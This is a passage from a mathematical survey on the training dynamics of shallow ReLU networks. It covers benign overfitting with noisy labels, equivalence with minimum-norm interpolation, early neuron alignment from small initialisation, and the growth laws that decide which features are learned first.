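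It remains to see how the classifier can fit the wrong labels at all. After the first step from zero, w is proportional to Σ_i y_i x_i. Suppose there are 100 examples in 1,000,000 dimensions, with standard Gaussian noise, ‖μ‖² = 1,000 and ten wrong labels. Up to a common factor, the margins are then about

- 1,080,000 on a clean training example,
- 920,000 on a mislabelled training example,
- 80,000, give or take 10,000, on a new example with a clean label.

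The classifier fits all 100 training labels, including the ten wrong ones, and is almost certain to classify a new input correctly. Nearly all of a training example's margin comes from its own noise vector, which is part of w. A new input is almost orthogonal to these noise vectors, so they contribute only the random error of 10,000. The signal adds up over the training set, since 90 examples contribute +μ and ten contribute −μ. Chatterji and Long compare the irrelevant coordinates to slack variables, which let the classifier fit a wrong label with limited harm elsewhere.

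If ‖μ‖² is only 100, the classifier still fits every training label, but the margin on a new clean example is about 8,000 with the same random error, and about a fifth of the predictions are wrong. The weights are just as balanced as before, so balanced weights don't guarantee good predictions when the signal is too weak.

The number that decides this is n‖μ‖⁴/d, which is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second. It appears in the theorem of Frei and colleagues, which says that gradient descent can bring the training loss as close to zero as desired while the test error is at most

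ρ + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

Test labels are also wrong at a rate of up to ρ. If the flips are random, no classifier can have an error below ρ, and the bound is the best possible up to the constant in the exponent. Chatterji and Long proved a similar bound for the linear max-margin classifier, but without the factor n in the exponent. The improvement comes from a better estimate of the norm of the weights. When n nearly orthogonal pushes have similar sizes, the length of their sum is only about 1/√n of the sum of their lengths.

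The constants in these proofs are far from practical. In the network proof, C_1 is at least 4, and the noise rate can be at most 1/(8R(1 + 3/γ²)), where R is the loss-ratio bound. For γ = 1/2, this allows about one wrong label in 100,000. The phenomenon appears under much weaker conditions in simulations. Chatterji and Long simulated max-margin classifiers with n = 100 examples, 10% wrong labels and dimension d up to 3,000, well below n² = 10,000. Training error was zero in every run. In one experiment, each informative coordinate agreed with the clean label 60% of the time. The test error approached the best possible value as d increased when the number of informative coordinates grew like d^0.55 or d^0.65, but stayed flat when that number grew like √d.

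Newer theory also allows higher noise rates. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) covers any rate between 0 and 1/2 for linear classifiers with a constant term, which Chatterji and Long had left out. The result requires, among other conditions, that the total variance of the inputs grow at least as fast as n^(3/2).

### Where the argument fails

Inputs that share a direction can make the ratio unbounded, as the example with inputs 1 and 2 on a line shows. Repeated examples weaken the bound more gradually. With k copies of one input, the ratio can reach k, which is not a constant if k grows with the data set. Copies with contradictory labels are worse because no classifier can fit them all, although the ratio stays bounded. If ten copies of an input have label +1 and one has label −1, the exponential loss is smallest when the copy labeled −1 has ten times the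 weight of each of the others.

For linear classifiers, having more examples than dimensions also usually rules out a bound. Suppose the data are separable and the weight ratios stay bounded. All margins then grow without limit while the differences between them stay bounded, so the margins become equal relative to the norm of w. The limiting direction must therefore give the same margin on all n examples. This condition gives n equations in d unknowns, which have no solution for typical inputs when n > d. A network has more freedom, and Frei and colleagues leave open whether benign overfitting can occur when n > d in a network with more parameters than examples.

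Their proof also depends on the leaky slope, because for ordinary ReLU γ is zero and 16C_1²/γ² is infinite. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, obtain a constant bound for a convolutional ReLU network with several classes and the cross-entropy loss, the multiclass version of the logistic loss. Each input has one patch with a class feature and another with noise whose covariance depends on the class. This bound also requires noise patches that barely overlap. The labels are all correct, so overfitting here means memorising the noise patches. If the features are weak and the noise has little class-specific structure, the test error stays above a constant even though the training loss approaches zero and the example weights stay balanced.

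Finally, the theorem of Frei and colleagues assumes fixed outgoing weights, which rules out the multiplicative growth of layers. It therefore describes how the loss distributes weight among examples, but not how some neurons outgrow others when both layers train.

### The connection with minimum-norm interpolation

The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest w that satisfies w·x_i = y_i for every example, and gradient descent on the squared loss finds it when started from zero. If the max-margin classifier has equal margins on all examples, it points in the same direction as this interpolator. When the weight ratios stay bounded on separable data, the margins become equal in the limit, so a linear classifier trained on the exponential or logistic loss ends up in the direction that the squared loss would have given.

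Support vectors are the examples with the smallest margin. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) showed that with enough dimensions, all training points usually become support vectors. This happens exactly when the max-margin and minimum-norm solutions coincide, as *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) notes. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) extended such results to kernel methods and structured features, such as Fourier features.

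The signs of the coefficients in the minimum-norm interpolator Σ_i β_i x_i give a simple test for a given data set. For linearly independent inputs, Lai and Muthukumar (2023), in *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, show that the interpolator points in the max-margin direction exactly when every β_i has the same sign as y_i. Gradient descent from zero only adds positive multiples of y_i x_i, so it can't produce a coefficient of the wrong sign. For the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 1), both with label +1, the interpolator is 3·(1, 0) − 1·(2, 1) = (1, −1), so the second example's coefficient has the wrong sign. The max-margin direction is (1, 0), where the margins are 1 and 2, and the weight ratio grows without limit even though there are as many dimensions as examples.

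For inputs with independent coordinates of equal variance, the directions coincide with high probability once d is much larger than n log n, and Lai and Muthukumar note that the log n factor is necessary. A loss-ratio bound that holds forever implies that the directions coincide, so on such data it can't hold when d is much smaller than n log n. Chatterji and Long's proof needs n² log n dimensions, though for data with two clusters, so it may be possible to lower this requirement considerably. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) gives a sharper bound for the end of training on nearly orthogonal data. It shows that the coefficients of the max-margin classifier differ by at most a factor slightly larger than the ratio of the largest to the smallest squared input length, which agrees with the factor of 4 for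 orthogonal inputs of length 1 and 2.

The exact match with the minimum-norm interpolator depends on the exponential tail. If the loss instead falls like 1/m for large margins m, the weight ratio for orthogonal inputs of length 1 and 2 still has a finite limit, 4^(2/3) or about 2.5, but the longer input's margin approaches 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times the shorter one's. This is because a bounded weight ratio allows the margins to differ by a constant factor when the tail is polynomial. When the tail is exponential, it allows only a constant difference, which becomes negligible as the margins grow. Lai and Muthukumar prove that for many losses, including polynomial ones, the direction still approaches the minimum-norm interpolator when d is much larger than n and the coordinates are independent with equal variance. The choice of loss then makes little difference because the inputs have almost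 equal lengths and are almost orthogonal.

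## How small neurons turn before they grow

The network theorem on bounded loss ratios assumes that the outgoing weights are fixed. When both layers train from a small initialisation, neurons first change direction, while they are still too small to affect the output, and then grow. The first phase, called early alignment, determines which directions are available to the network when the loss begins to fall.

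### One neuron when the output is near zero

While all outputs are close to zero, all examples have nearly the same weight, which is 1 for the exponential loss. If the objective is the average loss over n examples, the vector D_j in the equations for a neuron becomes

D(w) = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i, summed over the examples with w·x_i > 0.

D(w) is the average of label times input, with inactive examples counting as zero. It depends on the data and the direction of w, but not on the other neurons. Each neuron therefore moves independently, following dw/dt = a D(w) and da/dt = w·D(w).

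Only the slope of the loss at zero matters for early alignment, as in the first gradient step, so this alignment does not depend on an exponential tail. Min and colleagues note that their approximation for this phase also holds for the squared loss.

Now write r for the norm of w, v for its direction and s for the sign of a. For a balanced neuron, a = s r. The part of a D(w) that points along v changes the norm, and the rest changes the direction:

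d(log r)/dt = s v·D(v)

dv/dt = s [D(v) − (v·D(v)) v]

The norm does not appear in the second equation. A small neuron has a small outgoing weight, so its incoming vector moves slowly, but a short vector needs only a small displacement to turn through a given angle. These effects cancel exactly, so small neurons turn as fast as large ones. But the norm changes at a rate proportional to its size, so a neuron that starts very small must double many times before it noticeably affects the output.

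Suppose D is constant with length 1, and a positive neuron (one with a > 0) starts at a right angle to D with norm 0.001. Then its norm is r = 0.001 cosh t, and the sine of the angle between w and D is 1/cosh t.

| Time | Angle to D | Norm | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 40° | 0.0015 | 0.000002 |
| 2 | 15° | 0.0038 | 0.000014 |
| 3 | 5.7° | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
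| 5 | 0.8° | 0.074 | 0.0055 |
| 7.6 | 0.06° | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At time 3 the neuron has turned through 84 degrees, but its effect on the output, which depends on the squared norm, is still about 0.0001. By the last row the output is no longer small, so the approximation has broken down. If the neuron starts from a norm of 0.000001, it still comes within 5.7 degrees of the direction it is turning toward at time 3, but it reaches norm 1 only at time 14.5. A smaller initial norm delays visible growth without changing how long the neuron takes to turn.

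This separation depends on training both layers. If the outgoing weight is fixed at 1, the same neuron comes within 5.7 degrees at time 0.01, but its norm also grows at a steady speed from the beginning and reaches 1 at time 1, so there is no long period when the neuron has turned and the output is still negligible. On images of handwritten digits, Min and colleagues saw separate phases of turning and growing when both layers trained, but not when only the first layer did. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves that two small neurons can align in a time proportional to their initial norm, and the turning time in the fixed-weight calculation scales the same way.

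### Climbing a function on the sphere

The turning equation has a simple geometric meaning. For a unit vector v, define

G(v) = v·D(v) = (1/n) Σ y_i max(0, v·x_i).

G(v) measures how well the output of a neuron with direction v correlates with the labels. The bracketed term in the turning equation is the gradient of G along the unit sphere, so positive neurons turn in the direction that increases G fastest, and negative neurons turn in the direction that decreases it fastest. The neuron grows at rate s G(v).

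As a neuron turns, s G(v) rises at the rate ‖D(v)‖² sin²φ, where φ is the angle between v and D(v). The neuron stops turning only if D(v) is zero or v points exactly along or against D(v). The critical points where D(v) is nonzero are called extremal directions. A positive neuron normally settles at a maximum of G, and a negative neuron at a minimum.

We can find the extremal directions by cutting the sphere along the boundaries v·x_i = 0. Within each region, the set of active examples is fixed and D is a constant vector. A region therefore contains at most one extremal direction, and it contains none if both D and −D point outside it. The number of regions can grow like n^d, but Boursier and Flammarion observe that there are only one or two extremal directions in nearly all the data sets for which theorists have described training from start to finish.

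### A picture in the plane

Take three inputs of length 1 in the plane, at angles of 0° and 40° with label +1 and at 140° with label −1. A neuron is active on the inputs within 90 degrees of its own direction, which gives six regions:

| Neuron's direction | Active on | Direction of D |
|---|---|---|
| −90° to −50° | 0° | 0° |
| −50° to 50° | 0°, 40° | 20° |
| 50° to 90° | all three | 0° |
| 90° to 130° | 40°, 140° | 0° |
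| 130° to 230° | 140° | −40° |
| 230° to 270° | none | D = 0 |

Only two regions contain an extremal direction. G reaches its maximum of 0.63 at 20°, halfway between the positive inputs, and its minimum of −0.33 at 140°, the direction of the negative input. G is zero from 230° to 270° because no example is active there.

Positive neurons that start between −90° and 140° turn to 20°. Those that start between 140° and 230° are active only on the negative input. They also increase D, but by turning away from that input until they reach 230°, where they become inactive on it, D becomes zero and they stop permanently. If the starting directions are uniform, 64% of positive neurons settle at 20°, 25% become inactive during alignment and 11% are inactive from the start. For negative neurons, 58% settle at 140° and the rest end up inactive.

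A neuron that is inactive on all the training data contributes nothing to the training outputs, so it can be ignored from then on. It can still respond to a new input in a different direction from all the training inputs, but its contribution is tiny because its norm never grew.

### From a heuristic to finite bounds

This description of early training comes from Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. They noticed that a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons, trained to pass through five points on a line, usually produced linear interpolation, but produced much wigglier curves when the initial weights were larger. They argued that in the limit of vanishing initial weights and step size, the neurons collect at finitely many directions, so training can produce only finitely many functions, however large the network is.

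The argument by Maennel and colleagues covers the squared and logistic losses. If the initial weights have scale λ, the outputs are of order λ², so the true D differs from its value at zero output by order λ². They call the last part a "physicist's proof", and the result does not establish how small the weights must be in practice.

Min and colleagues gave an explicit bound for the exponential and logistic losses when gradient flow trains both layers from a balanced start. They require inner products to be positive between inputs with the same label and negative between inputs with different labels. The number μ is the smallest value, over all pairs, of y_i y_k times the cosine of the angle between x_i and x_k. For the three inputs in the plane, μ is 0.17, set by the inputs at 40° and 140°.

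Under this assumption, neurons can change their active set only in one direction. Consider a positive neuron that lies on the boundary w·x_i = 0 and is active on some other examples. Every term in D(w) has a positive inner product with y_i x_i, so the neuron turns towards y_i x_i. It therefore becomes active on example i if that example is positive, and inactive if it is negative. Because these changes never reverse, a positive neuron's active set changes at most n times.

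A neuron that is active on k examples and has not yet settled must change its active set within a time of order 1/(k√μ). In the slowest case, the neuron starts out active on all the negative examples and no positive ones. It then has to lose every negative example and gain every positive one, one at a time. It must gain its first positive example before it loses its last negative one, because otherwise it becomes inactive on all the data and stays so. Adding up 1/k over these stages gives a total time of order log n/√μ. By then, each positive neuron is active either on exactly the positive examples or on nothing, and each negative neuron on exactly the negative examples or on nothing. Any positive neuron that starts out active on at least one positive example avoids becoming inactive. Random initialisation gives this a probability of at least one half, so a few neurons of each sign are enough.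 (The bound is for the summed loss. With the average loss the same motion takes n times as long.)

The initial weights must be small enough for the neurons to finish aligning before the output becomes significant. Min and colleagues require the initial scale ε to be at most of order exp(−(n/√μ) log n)/√h, where h is the number of neurons. With n = 100, μ = 0.1, and all unstated constants set to 1, the exponential factor is about 10^(−632). Their experiments used an initial scale of 10^(−6).

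They also tested how alignment depends on μ, using two positive examples in the plane. When μ was about 0.1, every neuron that remained active ended up active on both examples. When μ was about 0.001, some neurons were still active on only one example after 7,000 steps, and one still was after 21,000. A smaller μ means a weaker push across the boundary. At μ = 0 the inputs are orthogonal and there is no push, so some neurons settle on single examples. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) shows that in this case each neuron aligns with a label-weighted sum of a subset of the examples and quickly becomes inactive on the others.

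### Why the trained weights have low rank

Training on data of this kind becomes much simpler once the neurons have aligned. The positive neurons that remain active respond to every positive example and to no negative one, so they act as a linear network on the training data. The negative neurons do the same for the negative examples. Min and colleagues prove that both groups stay in their regions for the rest of training. If each group contains at least one neuron, the loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t, starting at a time proportional to log(1/ε)/n, apart from a small correction for the width.

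The theorem also bounds the stable rank of the first-layer weight matrix by 2 in the limit. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it measures roughly how many independent directions the matrix uses. All neurons in one group have the same D at every moment, so their directions converge as they grow, and each group comes to resemble a single large neuron. Two groups therefore give at most two directions. The bound holds even if the network has thousands of neurons, and without any term in the loss that penalises rank.

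*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) extends the analysis to more than two classes with the cross-entropy loss. In the two-class case, alignment gives each class its own set of active neurons, so the vectors of neuron outputs for examples from different classes are orthogonal before the loss has fallen much.

### An experiment on handwritten digits

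Min and colleagues tested these predictions on images of the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Pixel values are never negative, so two raw images cannot have a negative inner product. After centring (subtracting the average image), images of the same digit usually have positive inner products and images of different digits usually have negative ones, although some pairs still violate the assumption.

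The network had 50 neurons. All weights were drawn independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10^(−6), without balancing. Gradient descent trained both layers with step size 0.002. At first, every neuron was nearly orthogonal to the summed images of either digit. After about 2,000 steps, the positive neurons pointed closely along the sum of the positive examples and the negative neurons along the sum of the negative ones. The neurons' norms began to grow noticeably after about 3,000 steps, and the loss fell. By step 15,000, the average incoming vector of each group, displayed as an image, looked like the centred average image of its digit.

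The stable rank fell below 2 and ended close to 1. This is consistent with the theorem but only weak evidence for it, because centring the images largely produces this result. The centred images sum to zero, so the sum over one digit is exactly minus the sum over the other, and neurons aligned with the two sums lie on a single line. The timing is better evidence, because the neurons had aligned about 1,000 steps before their norms grew. Alignment also worsened once the loss began to fall. The paper conjectures that this happened because some pairs of images violate the assumption, so neurons also had to fit examples from the other class.

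### Alignment on general data

Boursier and Flammarion drop the requirement that examples with the same label resemble each other. Their theorem covers almost any finite data set, ReLU and leaky ReLU activations, and losses whose slope changes at a bounded rate, such as the squared and logistic losses. The exponential loss fails this last condition only for very negative margins, which do not occur when the network's output is near zero. They start m neurons at scale λ/√m, with each outgoing weight at least as large as the norm of the neuron's incoming weight vector, and train both layers by gradient flow.

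They follow the neurons up to the time

τ = δ log(1/λ)/D_max,

where D_max is the largest length of D(w) and δ is any number below 1/3. Until then, each outgoing weight stays within a factor of λ^(−2δ) of its starting size. With λ = 10^(−6) and δ = 0.25, it can grow at most a thousandfold, from about 10^(−6) to 10^(−3), still divided by √m. At time τ, almost every neuron either points close to an extremal direction or is inactive on all the data. The remaining angle shrinks like a power of λ. Most of the turning takes a time that does not depend on λ, as in the one-neuron calculation, and the rest of the phase makes the alignment more precise.

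The theorem excludes neurons that start almost exactly opposite to their D, because these turn very slowly at first. In the calculation with ‖D‖ = 1, a neuron that starts at 179° from D takes time 7.7 to come within 5.7° of D, compared with 3 for one that starts at a right angle. The main version of the theorem also assumes that G has no saddle points, because neurons can stay near one for an arbitrarily long time. How small λ must be depends on the data but not on the number of neurons. How this threshold changes with n and d is unknown in this general setting.

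Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, generalise the network instead. They require only that multiplying all trainable weights by c multiplies the output by c². Two-layer ReLU networks satisfy this, as do deeper ReLU networks with exactly two trainable layers. In place of G, they use the neural correlation function

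N(θ) = Σ_i y_i f(x_i; θ).

Near zero, the trained weights divided by their initial scale approximately follow gradient ascent on N, up to a constant factor in time. If the initial scale is small enough, either their direction comes close to a critical point of N on the unit sphere or they shrink towards zero. For a single ReLU neuron with outgoing weight a, N equals n a ‖w‖ G(v), so this matches the earlier description.

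In one experiment, 20 neurons with the activation max(0, z)² were trained on 50 inputs in the plane. All 20 directions converged to critical points of N while the loss barely changed and the weights stayed small. The theorem does not give a usable threshold for the initial scale. It also assumes that the idealised flow has only one solution from the chosen start, an assumption that can fail at the kinks of ReLU. For example, gradient ascent on the function u_1|u_2| from (1, 0) can stay there for any length of time before it leaves.

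All these theorems describe gradient flow, but similar results exist for finite steps. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) studies gradient descent on ReLU networks that learn a linear function. From a small initialization, the neurons align within a number of steps inversely proportional to the step size. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) finds that neurons also turn before they grow when each update uses a single example. One such update can point in a very different direction from the average gradient, so the proof groups consecutive updates into blocks.

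### How alignment can leave a wide network stuck

As neurons align, they point in fewer directions, and fitting the data may later require a direction they have left. Boursier and Flammarion prove that this can stop a network of any width from fitting three points. Their example is a regression problem with the squared loss. Both layers of the ReLU network train by gradient flow from a small initialization, where each outgoing weight starts at least as large as the norm of its incoming vector.

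One data set that meets their conditions has target values 1, 0.1 and 1 at the positions −0.9, 0 and 0.9. With the constant coordinate appended, the inputs are (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1). Two neurons can fit these points exactly, with the V-shaped function

max(0, 1.056x + 0.05) + max(0, −1.056x + 0.05).

Training from a small start does not find it. All three labels are positive and every pair of inputs has a positive inner product, so G has a single extremal direction, (0, 1). Every positive neuron that is active on at least one point turns towards this direction and becomes active on all three points. The other positive neurons, about 27% if the starting directions are uniform, start inactive and never move. Negative neurons shrink or keep their size, because G is nowhere negative.

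The aligned neurons then grow together. Because they are all active on all three points, the network can only fit a straight line. It approaches the least-squares line, which here is the constant 0.7. The remaining errors, target minus output, are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3.

At this point the gradient is zero for the aligned neurons, because error times input sums to zero over the three points. To reduce the loss, the network would need a positive neuron that is active on only one of the left-hand and right-hand points. Many neurons had such directions at the start, but all of them turned to (0, 1) during alignment. The inactive neurons have zero gradient, so gradient descent cannot reactivate them.

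Negative neurons cannot help either. One active only on the middle point could lower the output there, but none exists, because the middle input is the average of the other two and any neuron active on it is also active on at least one of them. A small negative neuron active on all three points leaves the loss unchanged to first order, and one active on only some of them increases it. The average of half the squared error therefore stays at 0.09, although zero is attainable.

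Adding neurons does not help, because the new ones turn in the same way. The threshold for λ in the theorem is independent of width, so the failure persists even in the limit of infinitely many neurons. Earlier theorems in which infinitely wide two-layer networks reach the lowest possible loss do not apply here, because they require the neurons to keep covering all directions during training. Differentiable activations or infinite data guarantee this coverage, but here the activation has a kink and the data are finite. Maennel and colleagues had noted that with all-positive labels, vanishing initialisation can reduce the network to a single neuron. They expected a small but realistic initialisation to leave some neurons in every region, but on this data set no useful ones remain even at a finite initial scale.

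Boursier and Flammarion also ran gradient descent with 200,000 balanced neurons on three points that lie slightly outside their conditions. The targets were 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. After two million steps the network had settled on the least-squares line, which gives about 0.69, 0.67 and 0.64 at these points.

The failure depends on details of the setup. If outgoing weights can start smaller than their incoming vectors, some outgoing weights change sign during alignment. On the three-point data, this preserves enough directions for the network to fit all the points. With leaky ReLU, neurons that would otherwise be inactive keep moving, some very slowly, and a sufficiently wide network again fits the data. Neither change always prevents the failure. In another experiment, an unbalanced ReLU network trained on 40 points from an eight-neuron function ended up equivalent to a five-neuron network.

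Whether similar failures can occur in classification with an exponential-type loss is an open question. Boursier and Flammarion expect that they can, since neurons align in the same way and can turn away from the same directions. These failures cannot occur on the data of Min and colleagues as long as each group keeps at least one active neuron, because one direction per class is enough to classify every example correctly.

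## What sets a neuron's growth rate

After alignment, the neurons point in a few directions but are still too small to affect the output. The directions whose neurons grow fastest affect it first. For balanced neurons, one equation gives the growth rate.

### The growth law

While the outputs are near zero, a balanced neuron with norm r, direction v and outgoing sign s grows at the rate s G(v), its signed correlation with the labels. The same law holds throughout training and for any differentiable loss, as long as D uses the current example weights:

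d(log r)/dt = s v·D

Integrating it gives

r(t) = r(0) exp(∫ s v·D dt),

so the norm is the initial norm times the exponential of everything the neuron has accumulated along its path. An aligned neuron points along or against D, according to its sign, so it grows at a rate equal to the length of its D. Under the logistic loss all the early rates are half as large, which doubles every waiting time but leaves the order unchanged.

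The law also limits how soon a network can leave the early phase. With the summed loss, n examples and inputs of norm at most 1, D initially has norm at most about n. If h neurons start with norm ε, they must reach a norm of about 1/√h before the output can be of size 1, which takes at least about log(1/(ε√h))/n in time. Min and colleagues prove that their description of alignment stays accurate for a time of this order.

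### Two clusters with opposite labels

Suppose 70% of the examples sit at one unit vector and have label +1, and the other 30% sit at an orthogonal unit vector and have label −1. The objective is the average exponential loss. A positive neuron aligned with the large cluster has a D of length 0.7, and a negative neuron aligned with the small cluster has a D of length 0.3. Both start at norm 0.001, so the logarithm of the norm has to rise by 6.91 to reach norm 1. At constant rates of 0.7 and 0.3, this takes 9.9 units of time for the positive neuron and 23.0 for the negative one.

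When the faster neuron reaches norm 1, the slower one has norm 0.019. The output depends on the squared norm, so the faster neuron's effect is about 2,700 times as large, although its growth rate is 2.3 times as large.

These figures assume the example weights stay at 1, but the weights fall as the margins grow. If the network has one neuron per cluster, the margin on each cluster is r², and the faster neuron's rate falls to 0.7/e, or 0.26, by the time its norm is 1. Solving the equation with the true weights gives times of 10.8 and 25.2, and the slower neuron has norm 0.026 when the faster one reaches 1.

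If the outgoing weights are fixed at 1 and −1 and only the first layer is trained, the norm r of an aligned neuron grows at the rate dr/dt = ‖D‖. This growth is linear in time as long as the example weights stay constant.

| Trained layers | Example weights | Faster neuron reaches norm 1 | Slower neuron's norm then | Size of its output then | Slower neuron reaches norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
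| Both | constant | 9.9 | 0.019 | 0.0004 | 23.0 |
| Both | exponential loss | 10.8 | 0.026 | 0.0007 | 25.2 |
| First only | constant | 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 3.3 |
| First only | exponential loss | 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 5.7 |

The faster neuron's output is 1 at the moment of comparison in every row. Most of the gap therefore comes from training both layers. The exponential loss narrows the gap slightly by slowing the neuron that has already begun to fit its examples. The gap also narrows later, and with both layers trained, the margins at time 100 are 6.5 and 5.2.

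The effect of a larger initial norm also depends on whether the outgoing weights are trained. If two neurons share a direction and an active set, and one starts with twice the norm of the other, it keeps twice the norm and four times the effect for as long as both layers train. With fixed outgoing weights, the difference in norm stays at 0.001 and soon stops mattering.

### The same clusters with one label

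If both clusters have label +1, a positive neuron active on both has a D equal to 0.7 times one unit vector plus 0.3 times the other. This D has length √0.58, or about 0.76, so the neuron grows faster than one active on only the large cluster (0.7) or only the small one (0.3). Neurons active on only one cluster do not become active on both here, because the clusters are orthogonal.

The general neuron reaches norm 1 at time 9.1, again with constant example weights. By then the neuron on the large cluster has norm 0.57 and the one on the small cluster 0.015. For any two aligned neurons with the same initial norm r_0 and rates ρ > ρ′, the slower one has norm

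r_0^(1 − ρ′/ρ)

when the faster one reaches 1. This tends to zero with the initial norm, however close the rates are, but it can do so very slowly. Starting from a norm of one millionth instead of one thousandth only reduces 0.57 to 0.33.

### What decides which neuron is first

The time a neuron spends turning can be worked out exactly if D is constant. Let ρ be the length of D and b the component of w in the direction towards which the neuron turns. Then |a| grows at rate ρb and b at rate ρ|a|, so their sum grows like e^(ρt) and their difference dies away. For a balanced neuron that starts at an angle φ from its final direction, the norm is eventually r_0 cos²(φ/2) e^(ρt). It reaches 1 at about

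T = [log(1/r_0) + 2 log(1/cos(φ/2))] / ρ.

Several quantities enter this formula:

- The number of active examples. With 100 examples in total, a neuron active on 25 identical inputs of length 1 with the same label has a rate of 0.25.
- Their agreement. If the 25 inputs are orthogonal, the rate is only √25/100 = 0.05. If they are identical but five have the opposite label, it is 0.15.
- Their size. Doubling the length of every input doubles the rate.
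- The initial norm. It enters through its logarithm, so in the two-cluster example the slower neuron would have to start 52 times as large as the faster one to reach norm 1 at the same time.
- The initial direction. It determines which examples the neuron is active on, and therefore which D it aligns with.
- The time lost in turning. A start at 90° adds 0.69 to the numerator, compared with 6.91 for growing a thousandfold. A start at 170° adds 4.9.

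The number of neurons in a direction also matters, because k equal neurons have the same effect as one neuron with √k times the norm. A hundred neurons on the small cluster would together produce an output of size 1 at time 15.4, still later than a single neuron on the large cluster does.

### Why the global extrema of G come first

D generally changes as a neuron turns, so the simple formula no longer applies. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, handle this case for the logistic loss. They train both layers by gradient flow from a small balanced start, using a slightly smoothed ReLU and inputs of odd dimension. Let λ be the largest value of |G| on the unit sphere. They call a neuron prominent if it settles where s G equals λ, which is a global extremum of G.

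Since s G only rises as a neuron turns, a neuron whose s G settles at a smaller value λ_j never grows faster than λ_j, and its norm is at most r_0 e^(λ_j t). A prominent neuron approaches its final direction exponentially fast, so the integral of λ − s G over time is finite and its norm approaches a constant times e^(λt). That constant depends on the initial norm and the growth lost while turning. When D is constant, it equals r_0 cos²(φ/2).

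As the initial scale shrinks, the other neurons become negligible next to the prominent ones. The alignment theorems of Boursier and Flammarion and of Kumar and Haupt do not give this result, because they describe the neurons' directions without comparing their growth. Tsoy and Konstantinov then follow the prominent neurons until they reach a small constant norm. Up to that point, the network behaves like one with a single neuron per global extremum, whatever its actual width. This step requires that no training input be nearly orthogonal to a prominent direction.

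The theorem covers the features that come first, and these may not be enough to fit the data. With the 70/30 clusters and opposite labels, the only global extremum of |G| is the direction of the large cluster, but the network cannot classify the other 30% without the second direction. The theorem is also limited when two directions have nearly equal |G|, because they grow side by side at practical initial scales. If the split is 51/49 and both neurons start at norm 0.001, the slower one is at 0.76 when the faster one reaches 1. Reducing that 0.76 to 0.01 would require an initial norm of 10^(−51).

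### Alternating Gradient Flows

To find out which neurons grow next, we need to update D after the first neurons have changed the output. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for doing this in two-layer networks trained on the squared loss from small initial weights. The procedure divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones, which produce the current output. The residual is the target minus that output. A dormant neuron's utility is the average over the data of its output times the residual, with all its weights, taken as one vector, rescaled to length 1.

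For a balanced ReLU neuron, the utility is half of s v·D, with residuals in place of weighted labels in D. The growth rate is twice the utility, which is the growth law again. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns to increase its utility, independently of the others, while its accumulated growth is recorded.
2. The neuron whose accumulated growth first makes up for its small initial norm becomes active.
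3. The active neurons minimise the loss together. This gives a new residual and new utilities, and the remaining dormant neurons continue from the norms and directions they had reached.

An active neuron can also become dormant again if step 3 brings it back to zero.

The procedure also applies to other activations, for which the initial norm can matter much more. With the activation z², for example, a neuron's output is proportional to the cube of its weights' overall scale, so its norm r grows at a rate proportional to r² and the waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/r_0. Doubling the initial norm halves the wait, whereas for a ReLU neuron starting at 0.001 it shortens the wait by only 10%.

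Kunin and colleagues applied this to a network with squared activations that learns addition modulo p. The inputs are cyclic shifts of one vector, and the maximum utility of a frequency is proportional to the cube of its Fourier coefficient in that vector. In a test with p = 20 and 18 neurons, the vector contained three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order, at times close to those predicted. Halving a coefficient reduces the maximum utility to an eighth, which explains why the learning times were clearly separated.

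The procedure provably matches gradient flow in the limit of vanishing initialisation for diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own product of weights and there is no ReLU. There is no general proof. Many real loss curves have no visible steps, so the description may fit only some kinds of training.

### One neuron at a time on orthogonal data

A proof for ReLU networks followed in May 2026. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* assumes the squared loss, orthogonal inputs of length 1 and a balanced start, and trains both layers by gradient flow. As the initial scale α goes to zero, the loss alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops. During each plateau the network stays near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead downhill. Each drop happens when one new neuron fits all the examples that activate it and whose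 labels match its sign.

If we measure both time and the logarithm of a dormant neuron's norm in units of log(1/α), the log norm starts at −1 and rises piecewise linearly. Its slope is the length of D, where D now includes only the examples that no active neuron has fitted. The next neuron to activate is the first whose log norm reaches 0.

A neuron keeps its growth from earlier plateaus, so the next neuron to activate isn't always the one with the steepest current slope. Suppose all labels are +1 and there are three positive neurons. Neuron A is active on nine examples, B on seven of those and one other, and C on four that neither A nor B is active on. Their slopes are 3/n, 2.83/n and 2/n, so A activates first, at time n/3. By then B has completed 94% of its growth and C 67%. Only one of B's examples is still unfitted, so its slope drops to 1/n, half of C's. B still activates next because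 it needs only another 0.057n, while C would need 0.167n.

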